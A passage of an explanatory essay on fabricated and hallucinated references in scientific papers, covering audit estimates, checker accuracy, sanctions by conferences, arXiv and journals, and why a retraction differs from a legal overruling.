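The biomedical rate is too low, perhaps by a lot. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), the audit verified only the 97.1 million of 125.6 million references that came with a DOI or PubMed ID, so it would have missed any invented reference without one. Practical Neurology reports that the auditors estimated their precision, which CIDRAP gives as 91%, but not their recall, so nobody knows how many invented references they missed.

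Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references and counted how many more had no match than before ChatGPT existed. Using data up to August 2025, they estimated 146,932 invented references across four large collections for all of 2025. In PubMed Central, one of the four and the archive that Topaz's team used, their rate for August 2025 works out to about 14 invented references per 100 papers, while the *Lancet* audit found about 0.5 per 100 at the end of the year.

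Part of this gap must come from what the *Lancet* audit left out. But Zhao and colleagues did not confirm that each unmatched reference was invented, so garbled titles or growing use of obscure sources could also raise their estimate. The true figure is probably between the two. Both studies found that the problem grew quickly and that most affected papers contain only one or a few invented references. Zhao and colleagues also found invented references more often in papers by small teams and by people who had published little before.

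Invented references also get into the databases that people use for checking, as *Varghese* did. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and the number of entries that match no real publication has been growing. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, so an invented title cited in enough papers would have passed their test.

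The rise may not continue. The best models of late 2026 invent far fewer citations than the models used to write these papers, and Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried a November headline that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". But months can pass between writing and publishing a paper, so invented references from older models will keep appearing for a while.

### What conferences, journals and preprint servers do to authors

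The conference that rejected the 647 submissions was the International Conference on Learning Representations, which shares the initials ICLR with England's law reporters. Its software compared references with bibliographic databases and the web, but it flagged some real papers, such as ones whose foreign titles had been translated into English by the authors citing them. At least three people therefore looked at each flagged paper, and authors could appeal (ICLR, 2026).

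Human review is necessary even with a good checker. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, tested several checkers on references from real manuscripts, of which 2,889 were sound and 467 were faulty. Their own system caught 444 of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 149 of the sound ones, or about 5%. If only one reference in 400 were invented, about 22 of every 23 flags would be false alarms at the same rates.

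The commercial checker GPTZero did much worse in this test, wrongly flagging 1,358 of the 2,889 correct references, or 47%. But that rate can't be typical of how people use it. Naddaf and Quill report that GPTZero flagged 9,000 of the more than 700,000 citations it screened in submissions to the machine learning conference, about 1.3%, for manual checking. The test counted a reference as fake if any detail was wrong, including the author or the venue, and messy formatting clearly caused errors in some of the tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 correct references in a tidier set the researchers had prepared, but 48% of those from real manuscripts.

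The Association for Computational Linguistics went further with its 2026 conference. It rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted, after a final check found references to works that did not exist. It did so whether a person or a language model had invented the reference. ACL (2026) acknowledges that some authors had probably made travel plans. They could resubmit their papers, but only through the normal process.

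In May 2026 arXiv, the main server for preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. Its scientific director told CERN Courier (2026) that the evidence must be "incontrovertible", such as a nonexistent reference. All co-authors who agreed to be listed are normally responsible. After the ban, some authors' work must pass peer review elsewhere before arXiv accepts it, typically for three papers.

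Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban at scale. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references got past arXiv's moderators before the ban, which supports those doubts. Peer review may not catch many of these either. When the team followed 2,241 biology preprints to publication, 85.3% of the references they couldn't find in databases were still there, though some were presumably real works missing from the databases.

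Journals vary more in how they respond to fake references. The editor of a political economy journal told *Nature* that in January 2026 she rejected about a quarter of some 100 submissions for fake references and did not let the authors resubmit them. Sage and Taylor & Francis may allow a revision if the errors don't affect the conclusions, while Springer Nature withdraws the submission. If the paper is already published, journals usually correct or retract it. After a Springer Nature journal retracted a study of fertility in Hong Kong, the senior author gave up his post as associate dean.

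Like the penalties for lawyers, these fall on a named author and someone has to decide whether to impose them, but no opponent gains by exposing the error. Editors also have to check their own references. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial on academic freedom, written by the editors of one of its education journals, because it contained fake references. The editors could not explain how the references had got in.

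Researchers disagree about whether an invented reference is misconduct. Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik argue that it amounts to fabricating data when the references are themselves the evidence, as in a review. That seems right, since a review's data include the results of the studies it cites. The argument applies less clearly to a laboratory study with one invented reference in the introduction, because the experiment would still be sound after a correction.

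### Why a retraction isn't an overruling

A binding precedent gives a judge a reason to follow it that comes from the court's position rather than the merits of the decision. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart would have called this reason "content-independent". Joseph Raz added that an authoritative decision replaces some of the judge's own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. Frederick Schauer compared such a decision to a parent's "because I said so".

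Because the authority comes from the source, a higher court can end it. After the House of Lords overruled *New Bullas*, a High Court judge who preferred its reasoning couldn't follow it.

A scientific paper is only evidence for its claim, so when a journal retracts the paper, it withdraws its support without making the claim false. In one case Thelwall mentions, *Nature* retracted a paper that claimed superconductivity at close to everyday temperatures and pressures. According to the notice, the paper misdescribed its materials, measurements and data processing, but the notice did not state that the material wasn't a superconductor.

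How much a retraction should change someone's mind depends on the reason for it. In general,

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if it is false)

Suppose a doctor thinks a drug has a 20% chance of working, or odds of 1 to 4. A trial then reports a result that is four times as likely if the drug works, so the odds become even and the chance rises to 50%. If the journal retracts the paper because the researchers made up the data, the doctor should go back to 20%, not zero. If it retracts the paper because the same trial had already appeared in another journal, the chance should stay at 50%. A failed replication is evidence against the drug. If its result is three times as likely when the drug doesn't work, the chance falls from 50% to 25%, even though the first paper has no notice.

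Persuasive precedent is a good test of this distinction, because it is law but works more like evidence. Suppose an English judge finds an Australian decision convincing, and Australia's highest court later overrules it. The English judge has a reason to reconsider the decision but may still prefer it. Schauer thought the term "persuasive authority" was close to a contradiction, since a judge who has been persuaded isn't deferring to anyone. He suggested calling it "optional authority".

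The source of an argument matters as well as its persuasiveness. A judge will usually take a Privy Council decision more seriously than a trial court's, even if the reasoning is the same, just as a scientist trusts a careful laboratory more than a careless one. But while readers can assess the reasons set out in a judgment, they can't tell from reading a paper whether the measurements took place. A retraction for fraud therefore gives them information they could not have found for themselves.

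Some scientific documents work more like binding precedent. When a hospital requires its doctors to follow a treatment guideline, their duty comes from who issued it and ends when the hospital withdraws it. So the important distinction is whether someone uses a source as an instruction or as evidence, and lawyers and scientists do both.

### What "still stands" could mean for a factual claim

A citator can use short labels because its main question, whether a court has overruled the case on that point, has a definite answer. For a factual claim, "still stands" could mean that no journal has retracted the source, or that the claim is still probably true. The doctor's example shows that either can be the case without the other.

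Software can look up a paper's DOI to check whether the paper has been retracted. The result should include the date and reason for any retraction, because fabricated data and duplicate publication call for different responses. If there is no notice, the label should read "no retraction recorded as of 1 December 2026". A green tick would suggest that the paper is sound, but a missing notice is weak evidence of that, since almost none of the papers in Topaz's audit had been corrected.

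An AI system that finds a retraction should drop that paper and weigh the remaining evidence again. Its answer may not change if several independent studies agree. The system also has to check the studies that its cited source relies on. A review that pooled a retracted trial with nine others may have no notice of its own, so checking only the review's DOI would miss the problem.
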